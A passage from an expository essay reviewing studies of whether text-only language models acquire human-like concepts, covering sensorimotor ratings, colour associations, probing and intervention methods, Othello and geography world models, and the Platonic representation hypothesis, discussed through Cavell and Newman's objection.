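| Model | 4, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 5 |

The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings. For the woman, pasta and roses differ by 5 in taste and 2 in smell, so their distance is √(25 + 4), or 5.39. The other distances work the same way:

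| | Pasta–noodles | Pasta–rose | Noodles–rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.00 | 5.39 | 5.83 |
| Model | 1.00 | 4.24 | 3.61 |

The woman's distances, from smallest to largest, have the ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the model's have the ranks 1, 3 and 2. The analysis correlates these ranks. With d for the difference between the two ranks of a pair, and n for the number of pairs:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5

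In both the woman's ratings and the model's, pasta is nearest to noodles, but the two sets of ratings differ on which of these foods is further from a rose. The model's taste ratings for both foods are lower than the woman's, but this doesn't affect the comparison, which uses only the order of the distances.

The researchers did this with at least 50 words at a time, which gives 1,225 distances or more, and used all the scales in a domain together. The average correlations between each model and individual people were as follows:

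| | Training | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Neither company's models really show the gradual fall in performance from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features that Xu, Peng and colleagues describe. OpenAI's models did almost as well on the senses as on the Glasgow scales, but much worse on movement. Google's models did badly on the senses and no worse on movement. PaLM 2 failed to return ratings for many of the words, so its figure of 0.01 may partly reflect trouble with the task.

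GPT-3.5's 0.33 for the senses looks better than it is, because the table doesn't show how well people agree with each other. In the comparisons that did include this, GPT-3.5 fell well short of human agreement on all six senses. The low motor figures are the more consistent finding. The study offers two explanations for them, that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends on having a body. These ratings can't show which is right, because both explanations fit a movement like using the torso to pick up a suitcase, which few people write about and a model has never done.

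### A base model picks the odd one out

GPT-3.5 is not purely a text-only system, because OpenAI adjusted it using human ratings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by using base models, mainly the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Base models are bad at giving ratings, so the researchers gave the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it predict the word. They put examples of other descriptions with their words before each description. Llama 3 produced exactly the intended word 80% of the time with one example and 89% of the time with 24.

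To test whether the model was simply copying, the researchers paired one description with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then gave the same description again. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The other examples apparently showed that the task was to name things in ordinary English.

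The researchers then measured the similarity between the vectors that the model had computed from the descriptions. These similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors. The vectors also predicted how people rate things in one category on a scale, such as animals by speed. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and scale, and was weakest for clothing by age.

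People had also looked at pictures of three things and chosen the odd one out. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, someone judging by kind would choose the fire engine, while someone judging by colour would choose the banana. Llama 3's vectors predicted people's choices 52% of the time, a little over halfway from chance (33%) to the highest achievable score (about 68%, because people disagreed with one another). The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture.

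Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone. That seems right for the relations between kinds of things and for many of their features. The model's failures with colour resemble those of people born blind, who also sorted animals by colour quite differently from sighted people. However, the model worked from short descriptions while people looked at photographs, and a description of a strawberry may not mention that it is red. Part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from what the model failed to learn.

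### What comes to mind

A rating scale specifies which feature the person or model should think about. Psychologists also use a freer task called property generation, in which participants get a word and list whatever comes to mind. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a concert they loved and creativity.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave this task to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used 293 abstract nouns from an earlier study of people and asked for four properties each time. Another model sorted the properties into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and word association. The models listed more word associations and fewer inner states than people did.

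The researchers correlated the proportions across words, separately for each category, and averaged the four results. They did this because a model could match the overall proportions without capturing the differences between words. For example, suppose feelings make up half of what people list for "guilt" but only a twentieth of what they list for "theory". A model that mentioned feelings about a quarter of the time for both words would get the total right but miss the difference.

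| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the third task, the models rated how strongly they related each noun to concepts such as colour, emotion, morality or time. Larger models gave ratings closer to people's, but they did no better at listing properties. The models' lists were also much more similar to one another than to people's.

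Some of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it. The first set of nouns came from a German study, so they compared German speakers' answers with models' answers to English translations. This can't be the main reason, since the second set gave much the same result. Using a model to sort the answers also made little difference, because sorting three models' answers by hand changed the correlations by only about 0.01. The human ceiling of 0.97 is a more serious problem because it comes from comparing two groups of people, and differences between individuals largely cancel out within a group. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times. A single person would presumably also score well below 0.97, though this wouldn't explain why all the models neglect feelings.

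The difference between the tasks suggests that the models have information about how concepts relate to feelings and the senses, but don't use it as people do when nobody asks for it. Chlapanis and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They also examined two small Gemma models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into simpler features. Some features tracked these dimensions of meaning, and strengthening one made the model list more properties of the matching kind.

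Ratings alone can therefore overstate how similar two concepts are. Similarly, the blind participants could say that bananas are yellow but gave colour less weight when they compared fruits. Cavell holds that people understand each other's new uses of words because they share interests and feelings. Sharing these partly means that the same things come to mind unprompted. If guilt makes most people think of a sinking stomach and a chatbot responds with "innocence", they may still agree about who is guilty, but what they say next will probably differ.

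Chlapanis and his co-authors blame the gap on training models to predict words from other words, and expect that more text won't close it. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that predicted perfectly how people fill in such a questionnaire would give the same answers as people, including those about feelings. The gap may instead arise because companies train their chatbots to be informative and to avoid claiming feelings, which would favour dictionary-like answers. Giving a base model some completed questionnaires and having it fill in another for a new word would help to decide between these explanations.

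### Training a model on people's ratings

A model that gives poor ratings even when asked for them may lack the information or may just be bad at the task. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini. The model's initial ratings for the 11 Lancaster dimensions were poor. Their best correlation with people's ratings was 0.51, and the correlation for sight was −0.08, no better than random numbers would give. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to handle images, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee good ratings.

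The researchers then trained the model further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on other words. Seven of the 11 correlations rose above 0.8, and the lowest, for taste, was 0.56. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's ratings of English words, including its ratings for movement, even though the Dutch training covered only the senses.

These gains suggest that much of the information was already in the model. A model can learn how people use the scale from a rating for "thunder", but it can't learn how "velvet" feels from that rating. If it then rates "velvet" correctly, it must have learned about velvet from its earlier training, and its original ratings underestimated what it could work out. But Wu and colleagues got little improvement when they trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, so part of what it learned from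 the ratings was probably how to do the rating task.

The same doubt applies to the motor ratings in the study of 4,442 words. GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's, but training it on a few thousand human ratings might have brought them much closer. A model trained this way is no longer text-only, because people based those ratings on their own senses.

### What colour is "gricker"?

None of these studies tests projection, Cavell's term for carrying a word into a new context. *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler, Guilbeault and co-workers, 2025) tests it with colour words, comparing men with normal colour vision, colour-blind men, professional painters and GPT-3.5.

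Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) describes a study in which more than 500 men with normal vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose from a dozen colours the one that best matched each word. GPT-3.5 answered each question more than 100 times. The list included words with familiar colours, such as "grass" and "blood", and words with no standard colour, such as "shame", "sociology", the numbers from one to five and made-up words like "gricker". For any given word, 20% to 40% of the people in each group chose the same colour, compared with about 8% expected by chance. People most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker".

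GPT-3.5's answers were even more consistent, which surprised the researchers. It chose blue for "math" more reliably than people did, but it overwhelmingly chose green for the made-up word "gricker". Spelling may have contributed, since "green" and "grey" also begin with "gr". Overall, the colour-blind men's associations were much closer to the other men's than GPT-3.5's were.

The researchers also asked for the colour least like each word. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. Guilbeault says that GPT-3.5's answers to such questions are often nonsensical, while people "ace this". Nothing about mathematics makes pink the correct answer, so answers are judged by whether other people would give them or see their point. Projection is judged by the same standard, so the test is fair for Cavell's purposes.

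Participants also interpreted familiar colour metaphors such as "red alert" and new ones such as "a very pink party". GPT-3.5 often failed to explain the new ones coherently. Painters were the most likely to draw on their experience of colour to understand the new ones. GPT-3.5 made the kind of error one would expect if Cavell is right about why people's projections agree. But it is only one old model, and its successors may explain new metaphors coherently.

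The result from the colour-blind men is limited evidence. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if these men relied only on the statistics of language, their answers should have been closer to the model's. He points out that they have emotions, hear sounds and see at least shades of grey, all of which could help them with a metaphor. But most colour-blind men also see many colours, and they presumably grew up with much the same schooling, jokes and football shirts as the other men. The result doesn't show which of these made the two groups' answers similar. People born blind would be a better test of whether seeing colours matters.

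A newer study seems to conflict with this one. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate how strongly people associate each of 71 colours with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's (*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*). An earlier conference abstract on the project, *Estimating human color-concept associations from multimodal language models*, gives an average correlation of 0.67, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. GPT-4 did best with concepts that people link to a few definite colours. Nadler and his co-workers deliberately chose many words that have no such links, so the two results may well be compatible. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, which might explain its success, but so might other differences between the two models.

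### Why two commercial models make a poor experiment

Xu, Peng and colleagues tested whether training on images explained why GPT-4 agreed with people better than GPT-3.5 did. If so, the improvement should be greatest for features related to sight. In people's ratings, how easy something is to imagine correlates at 0.69 with how much they experience it by seeing, while taste has almost no correlation with sight (0.01). GPT-4's advantage was larger for more visual features, and how visual a feature was accounted for 70% of the variation in that advantage, compared with 26% for Gemini's advantage over PaLM 2.

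Comparing the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cannot show how much training on images contributed, because the scores also reflect other differences between the models. OpenAI has not published the details, but the two models differ in their text and later training, and almost certainly in size.

The differences between features give a little evidence about whether training on images explains GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. GPT-4's ratings of how concrete a word is correlated at 0.93 with people's, up from 0.71 for GPT-3.5, while both models scored 0.64 for excitement. If GPT-4 were simply better at everything, its ratings of excitement should have improved too, so images may have helped with concreteness. But GPT-4 also improved on taste. When the researchers compared the models with individual people, GPT-3.5's agreement about taste was 2.8 standard deviations below the agreement between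 people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Photographs of food don't show how it tastes, so more or better text is a likelier explanation for that improvement. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that images were not essential.

Yang and colleagues provide a way to see how misleading such comparisons can be. Of their questions about perception, 1,000 are visual, for example which way the opening of a 7 faces after you rotate it. The scores below are for the visual questions only, on which people scored 85%:

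| First model | Second model | Main difference | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Images, size, data, later training | 39.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen-Max | Qwen-VL-Max | Images and unpublished differences | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | Size; both text-only | 39.1% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion weights | Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | Training with images | 52.8% | 54.5% |

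The model with images scored 20 percentage points higher than the one without in the first row but lower in the second, so neither row alone establishes the effect of images. The third row shows that a text-only model can gain nearly 11 points from being larger. The fourth row is the closest to an experiment, because the developers built the second model on the same text model as the first. The second model scored less than two points higher. Qwen-Max, which had no images, had the best visual score of any model in the study.

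### Adding pictures to the same model

Yang and her co-authors found similarly small gains in three other such pairs. The gain on the visual questions averaged 2.7 points across all four pairs. They also tested whether a model's vectors put a sensory word closer to its synonym than to its antonym, such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big". On this test, images made almost no difference to most models, and VisualBERT scored 8 points lower than BERT, the text-only model it was based on. Many errors came from similar spellings, as when some models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened".

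The text-only models did much better on questions about the other senses. Qwen-Max scored 87.9% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, nearly matching people's 88%. Text evidently contains a great deal about which foods are bitter and which fruit has the roughest skin. The models were wrong most often on questions about space, such as where the edges of a rectangle end up after someone flips it over.

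Seeing may add a lot to a concept, even though training on images improved the models only a little. Yang and colleagues point out that developers usually train these models on still pictures with captions, which mostly describe what is on the surface. Pictures of a folded sheet, for example, don't show the folding. Children also see objects long before they can read about them, whereas the developers added pictures to models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. That text may have already taught the models most of what a caption could teach.

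### Training on what one child hears

Training small models from scratch avoids this problem, because the experimenter can include or leave out images from the beginning. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas trained models on different amounts of text, with and without matching pictures. Pictures helped the models learn word meanings when there was little text, but the advantage shrank with more text and sometimes disappeared. If this holds for larger models, it would explain why Yang and her co-authors found such small gains. It also suggests that models learn some of the same things from pictures and text, although the researchers did not find the two fully interchangeable.

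In an earlier study, *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) trained models on transcripts of what people said to one small child, recorded by a camera he wore on his head. The models learned to group words by grammar and by meaning, for example animals with animals. Adding the video made them somewhat better at predicting words in context, especially nouns and verbs, but did not fundamentally change how they represented the words. A text-only model can therefore begin to sort words into kinds from a few dozen hours of speech to a toddler.

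Later work has not yet found a reliable way for models to learn more from pictures. In 2024, the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on amounts of text closer to what children hear, added a division for models trained on both images and text. None of the entries in that division beat the organisers' own models. This may be due to the methods people have tried so far rather than a limit on what models can learn from pictures.

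Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, trained a model on 61 hours of the same child's video recordings, made when he was between six months and about two years old. The model was trained to match each frame with what someone was saying at the time. When tested with a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It could sometimes recognise a kind of object even when the one pictured looked unlike those in the child's home.

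This model could make hardly any inferences about the things it recognized. It could pick out a ball, for example, but couldn't have said whether one would roll down a hill. Its training differed in kind from the text-only model's, so comparing them isn't a controlled test, but it does show what each source of training data can supply. A model trained only on the transcripts might learn that people throw balls and lose them under the sofa, but it could not choose among the four pictures.

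## What models contain about the world, and what matching structure proves

Most of these comparisons rely on what a model produces, such as its ratings or its choices between pictures. Researchers can also examine the vectors it computes while producing them. If a text-only system's vectors for city names are arranged like the cities on a map, the system has apparently learned something about the earth as well as about sentences. How much this shows depends on whether the model uses the arrangement, and on what can be inferred from a match between the arrangement of vectors and the arrangement of things.

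### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal states. To build one for latitude, they give the model thousands of place names, record the vector it computes for each, and look for weights that turn the vectors into latitudes. Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, (1.5, 0.4) for Paris and (0.8, 0.6) for Cairo. Weights of 30 and 10 then give both latitudes to the nearest degree:

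Paris: 30 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.4 = 49

Cairo: 30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 30

Researchers test the probe on a place they left out when fitting its weights. If that place is Oslo and its vector is (1.9, 0.3), the probe predicts a latitude of 60, which is right. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every place the average latitude.

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so a probe has thousands of weights and may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. Researchers keep the same vectors but shuffle the answers, so that Oslo might get Lima's latitude, and train the probe again. The new score can't come from geography in the model. The real score minus the control score is the probe's selectivity.

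Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A historian can date a letter from the watermark in the paper, though the watermark didn't affect what the writer wrote. To test for use, researchers intervene by changing the model's state and letting it carry on. They might move the vector for Oslo until the probe reads a latitude of 30 instead of 60, then see whether the model describes Oslo's winters as mild. They also make changes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance may alter the output. If only the targeted change has the expected effect, the model was probably using what the probe had found.

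### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and two other models trained on text. They compared the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look. They placed each word in CIELAB using an earlier study in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour chips.

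They compared the order of the distances in the two spaces, as in the example of pasta, noodles and roses. With the colour words in simple sentences such as "I have a red skirt", BERT's best correlation was 0.24. This is low but unlikely to be due to chance, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector as word2vec does, reached 0.23.

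A probe trained to predict a chip's coordinates did much better, with a selectivity of up to 0.78. But Abdou and colleagues made each chip's vector by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it, so a chip that half the people called "blue" and half "green" got a vector halfway between the two. Even with arbitrary vectors for the 18 words, a probe could probably place such chips fairly well, because the people who named the chips had supplied much of the structure. This may be why simple counts of neighbouring words also reached 0.70 or more. The low correlations are therefore better evidence about the models.

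Results are similar for newer and larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested five text-only models with colour descriptions in several languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with CIELAB, the models reached only 0.20 to 0.26 on samples of 122 English descriptions. The match was usually best in the earliest layers, and for three of the models it was best before any layer had processed the words. Descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal".

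The arrangements for different languages matched one another much better, at 0.60 to 0.71 before the first layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how languages talk about colour, not how colours look. The results fit that conclusion, but the two are hard to separate fully, since speakers of Polish and Korean agree about colours partly because they see much the same ones. A probe could also tell warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7% accuracy, but a description containing "red" or "blue" makes that easy. The researchers did not intervene on the models' states, so they can't tell whether the models use any of this information.

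### A board the model never saw

The best-known intervention of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games. Each move was just a token, with nothing to indicate that it was a square on a board. The model learned to choose legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01%.

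Li and his co-authors then tried to read from the model's states whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 26% for an untrained model. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. They next altered the model's state until this probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions mostly changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the state was left alone. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game.

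Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works very well if it reads whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. This is a convenient way for the model to keep track of the discs, because the rules are the same for both players. The earlier linear probe failed because the researchers had trained it to read the discs' colours. Other probes may also have failed because researchers looked for information in a form the model doesn't use.

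In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they developed similar board features. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) were more skeptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. When a model got the board wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal next moves as the correct one. If two positions differ in one corner but allow the same moves, a model trained to predict legal moves gains little at that point from distinguishing them.

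These findings are compatible. A model can encode the board well enough for a probe to read it, and use that information to choose moves, without relying on the whole board when it learns a new task.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa and his colleagues had already shown that good predictions can be misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and a probe could usually read from their states which junction the taxi had reached. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' turns, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles.

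The researchers tested coherence by comparing different journeys to the same corner. If going north and then east brings a taxi to the same corner as going east and then north, the same onward routes are possible after either journey. The models often accepted a route after one journey and rejected it after the other. These errors seldom mattered on ordinary trips, but they did when the researchers forced detours. With detours at 1% of turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Models trained on random wandering did better, perhaps because their training data included more of the turns that sensible drivers avoid.

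The 2025 paper made the same point with simulated planets. A transformer trained on their orbits predicted their positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found looked nothing like this and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

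None of these models learned from ordinary text, which includes physics textbooks that state Newton's law and many complaints about detours. A large language model's knowledge of New York may therefore be less muddled than the taxi model's. But accurate predictions, or even a successful probe, don't prove that a model has a coherent map.

### Places, dates and British spelling

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama 2, a family of base models trained on text. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places it had not been fitted to. Predictions of the death years of 37,539 historical figures reached 0.84. The result for places within New York City,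 many of them obscure, was much lower, at 0.36.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model's states showed only which country a place is in, a probe could learn the latitude of each country from the training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. To check this, they left out whole countries when they fitted the probe. The probe then placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model had learned some geography of its own.

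They also intervened on one neuron, a unit of the network, whose activity rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. The model had to complete sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", and fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the decade it predicted. This is better evidence than any probe score that the model uses such information, though it concerns dates and not the map.

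Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this a probe could find without a language model. He gave the same task to fixed word vectors like FastText's. He also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so that places with the same name have different ones. These are his results for places, with the smallest Llama 2 model:

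| Vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Fixed vector for each place | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama 2 is clearly the best, but its high R² is less impressive because giving every place the average coordinates of its country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out a continent, predictions from every kind of vector were worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. He found similar overlaps between fixed vectors and language models for sentences about pain and stories about emotions.

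One of his own tests is more favourable to Llama 2. He removed from the model's states everything that a linear probe could use to tell which country a place was in, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe ordered places within their countries noticeably better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The states therefore contain some information about where places are within a country. The original probe mostly missed it, presumably because sorting places by country was enough to get a good score.

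To find out what the fixed vectors contained, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were closest to those of eastern or western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities. These associations are hard to call a map, but they still carry information about the world. British spelling, for example, is more common in India than in Mexico because the British ruled India.

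### Why the months form a circle

Text contains this information because people's subjects depend on when and where things happen. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what follows for word vectors. They assume that how often two months appear near each other depends on how common each one is and how far apart they are in the year:

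P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i) is the frequency of month i, P(i, j) is how often months i and j occur together, and C is larger for months closer together. "May" and "June" then get the same value of C as "October" and "November". Karkada and colleagues prove that a program which learns vectors from such counts will arrange the months in a circle. If t is the number of the month, its two most important coordinates are proportional to

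(cos 30t°, sin 30t°)

January is then at 30°, April at 120° and July at 210°. On a circle with a radius of 1, any two months that are three months apart are √2 from each other. The months form the predicted circle in Wikipedia word vectors and in the internal states of larger language models. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years and a rough map for American states.

When the researchers removed the information about how often months occur together, the remaining statistics were enough to restore the circle, because thousands of other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December, for instance, and "beach" with August. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry, including those that musicians use to relate major and minor chords.

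Karkada's result weakens the contrast that Gurnee and Tegmark, and Barenholtz, draw between a map and mere statistics. If nearby places appear together in text because they are near each other, a summary of the statistics will be partly a map. Barenholtz is right that a probe can't show that a large network has built something more elaborate than such a summary. But even simple statistics contain a good deal of the world's layout, which is encouraging for a text-only system.

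### Do text and pictures converge?

Researchers chose small domains such as colours, months and cities because they knew what arrangement to look for. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed much more broadly that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on the same statistical model of reality as they improve. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. Text and images are like shadows of the same things, so models that learn enough from either should come to resemble each other.

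To measure this, Huh and his co-authors took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each caption, they found the ten nearest captions in a language model's vectors, and for its picture, the ten nearest pictures in an image model's vectors. If a lighthouse's caption and picture have two of these ten neighbours in common, the score for that pair is 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. They left open whether this was a strong match obscured by noise or a weak one.

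Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, complain that the 2024 paper runs together five claims:

- Models trained on different kinds of data have a structure in common.
- They have more in common as they improve.
- The common structure represents the world accurately.
- It is becoming more accurate.
- It represents reality at its most fundamental level.

They defend only the claim of a common structure and reject the claim about fundamental reality. Dragons are near serpents and monsters in English, in Portuguese and in pictures, although dragons don't exist. Water at room temperature feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, so "warm" may not pick out anything fundamental either. These are good objections to the strongest claim, but they may rest on a more literal reading of Plato than Huh and his co-authors had.

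The proof by Huh and colleagues assumes that observations correspond one-to-one with events in the world. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing doesn't record observations at all. The assumption is also unrealistic for writing that does, since "Snow fell on the pass" would fit thousands of different photographs.

A match can also have less interesting causes. Ramidi and Scharp warn that the methods for producing vectors may make different kinds of data look more alike than they are. They add that all the data come from human beings on earth. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so a common structure may partly reflect human interests. Such a structure would still be relevant to Cavell's question, since he thinks shared interests help determine how we use words.

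### Telling a model to see

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that the match between text and images depends on what the model is doing. They gave captions to Qwen3 models, which were trained on text, and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Each model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its states over those tokens.

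Telling the largest model to "see" moved its states towards those of an image model and away from those of a sound model. Telling it to "hear" had the opposite effect. Given a caption about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette, but no instruction to see, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimps, and the neighbours were other dishes.

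The title of the paper is a little misleading, since the models don't perceive anything. The simplest explanation for the match is that the model wrote a description of how the thing looks, and that descriptions of similar-looking things resemble each other. The instruction had no such effect on the model's states when the model processed the caption without writing a continuation, and rewriting the continuation without words for sights and sounds weakened the match. "Describe" could work better than "imagine", and a sentence such as "they imagined seeing" had much less effect than a command. Wang and colleagues infer that the models were following the command, as developers had trained them to do.

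The finding is still interesting because the descriptions had to suit the particular caption; adding ten random visual words made the match worse. Asking a model to imagine seeing a scene also raised its score on yes-or-no questions about captioned pictures, but only from 64.8% to 67.1%. As with the property lists that Chlapanis and colleagues collected, what a model writes unprompted can understate what it has learned.

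### Newman's objection

If a text-only model matched the world's structure very closely, would its states be about the world? Bertrand Russell faced a similar problem in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he argued that physics tells us only about the structure of the world outside our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if we knew only the structure of that world, we would know almost nothing about it.

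Someone might tell you that there is a relation among a key, a cup, a pen and a coin with the structure of a ring, in which each thing leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. This is certainly true, because in logic any list of pairs counts as a relation, and you can pair the key with the cup, the cup with the pen, the pen with the coin and the coin with the key. You could do the same with any four things, so you have learned only that there are four of them. Newman made this argument against Russell, who wrote to him and admitted that he was right.

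By the same reasoning, *some* relation among a model's states trivially has the structure of the colours. So does some relation among the grains in a bucket of sand, if there are enough grains. Studies of colour words avoid this problem by specifying the relations beforehand. Abdou and colleagues compared how similar the words' vectors are with how similar the colours look. The two could easily have failed to match, as they did after shuffling.

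Researchers may measure a similarity between vectors that the model doesn't use. They can test this by changing a vector's position. If that changes what the model does next, the similarity relation plays a part in how the model works. Li and his co-authors showed this for Othello, but few studies of colour or geography have done the same.

### Turning the colour circle

Specifying the relation doesn't remove the whole problem. Imagine that people see exactly six colours, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 1. Neighbouring colours are 1 apart, colours two steps apart are √3 apart (about 1.73), and opposite colours are 2 apart. A text-only model has six states with exactly the same distances between them. It is tempting to match them as in the middle column, but the right-hand column fits equally well:

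| State | A match | The same match, turned one step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Orange |
| B | Orange | Yellow |
| C | Yellow | Green |
| D | Green | Blue |
| E | Blue | Purple |
| F | Purple | Red |

States A and C are two steps apart, as are red and yellow, and orange and green. Comparing distances can't show that A stands for red and not orange. You can turn the circle six ways, and six more if you flip it over first, so 12 pairings match perfectly. The distances rule out the other 708 of the 720 ways to pair six states with six colours, but they don't determine what any single state stands for.

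The months have the same problem in Karkada's idealised model. Moving every month one place round the circle leaves the intervals between them unchanged, and Karkada and her co-authors note that such shifts don't change the statistics they use. So nobody could tell which month was January from the counts for pairs of months alone.

A few labels would identify the correct match. If we know that A is red, two matches remain, because we can still flip the circle about the line through red and green, which swaps orange with purple and yellow with blue. If we also know that B is orange, only one match is left. But a text-only system gets no such labels from outside the text.

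### Lopsided structures

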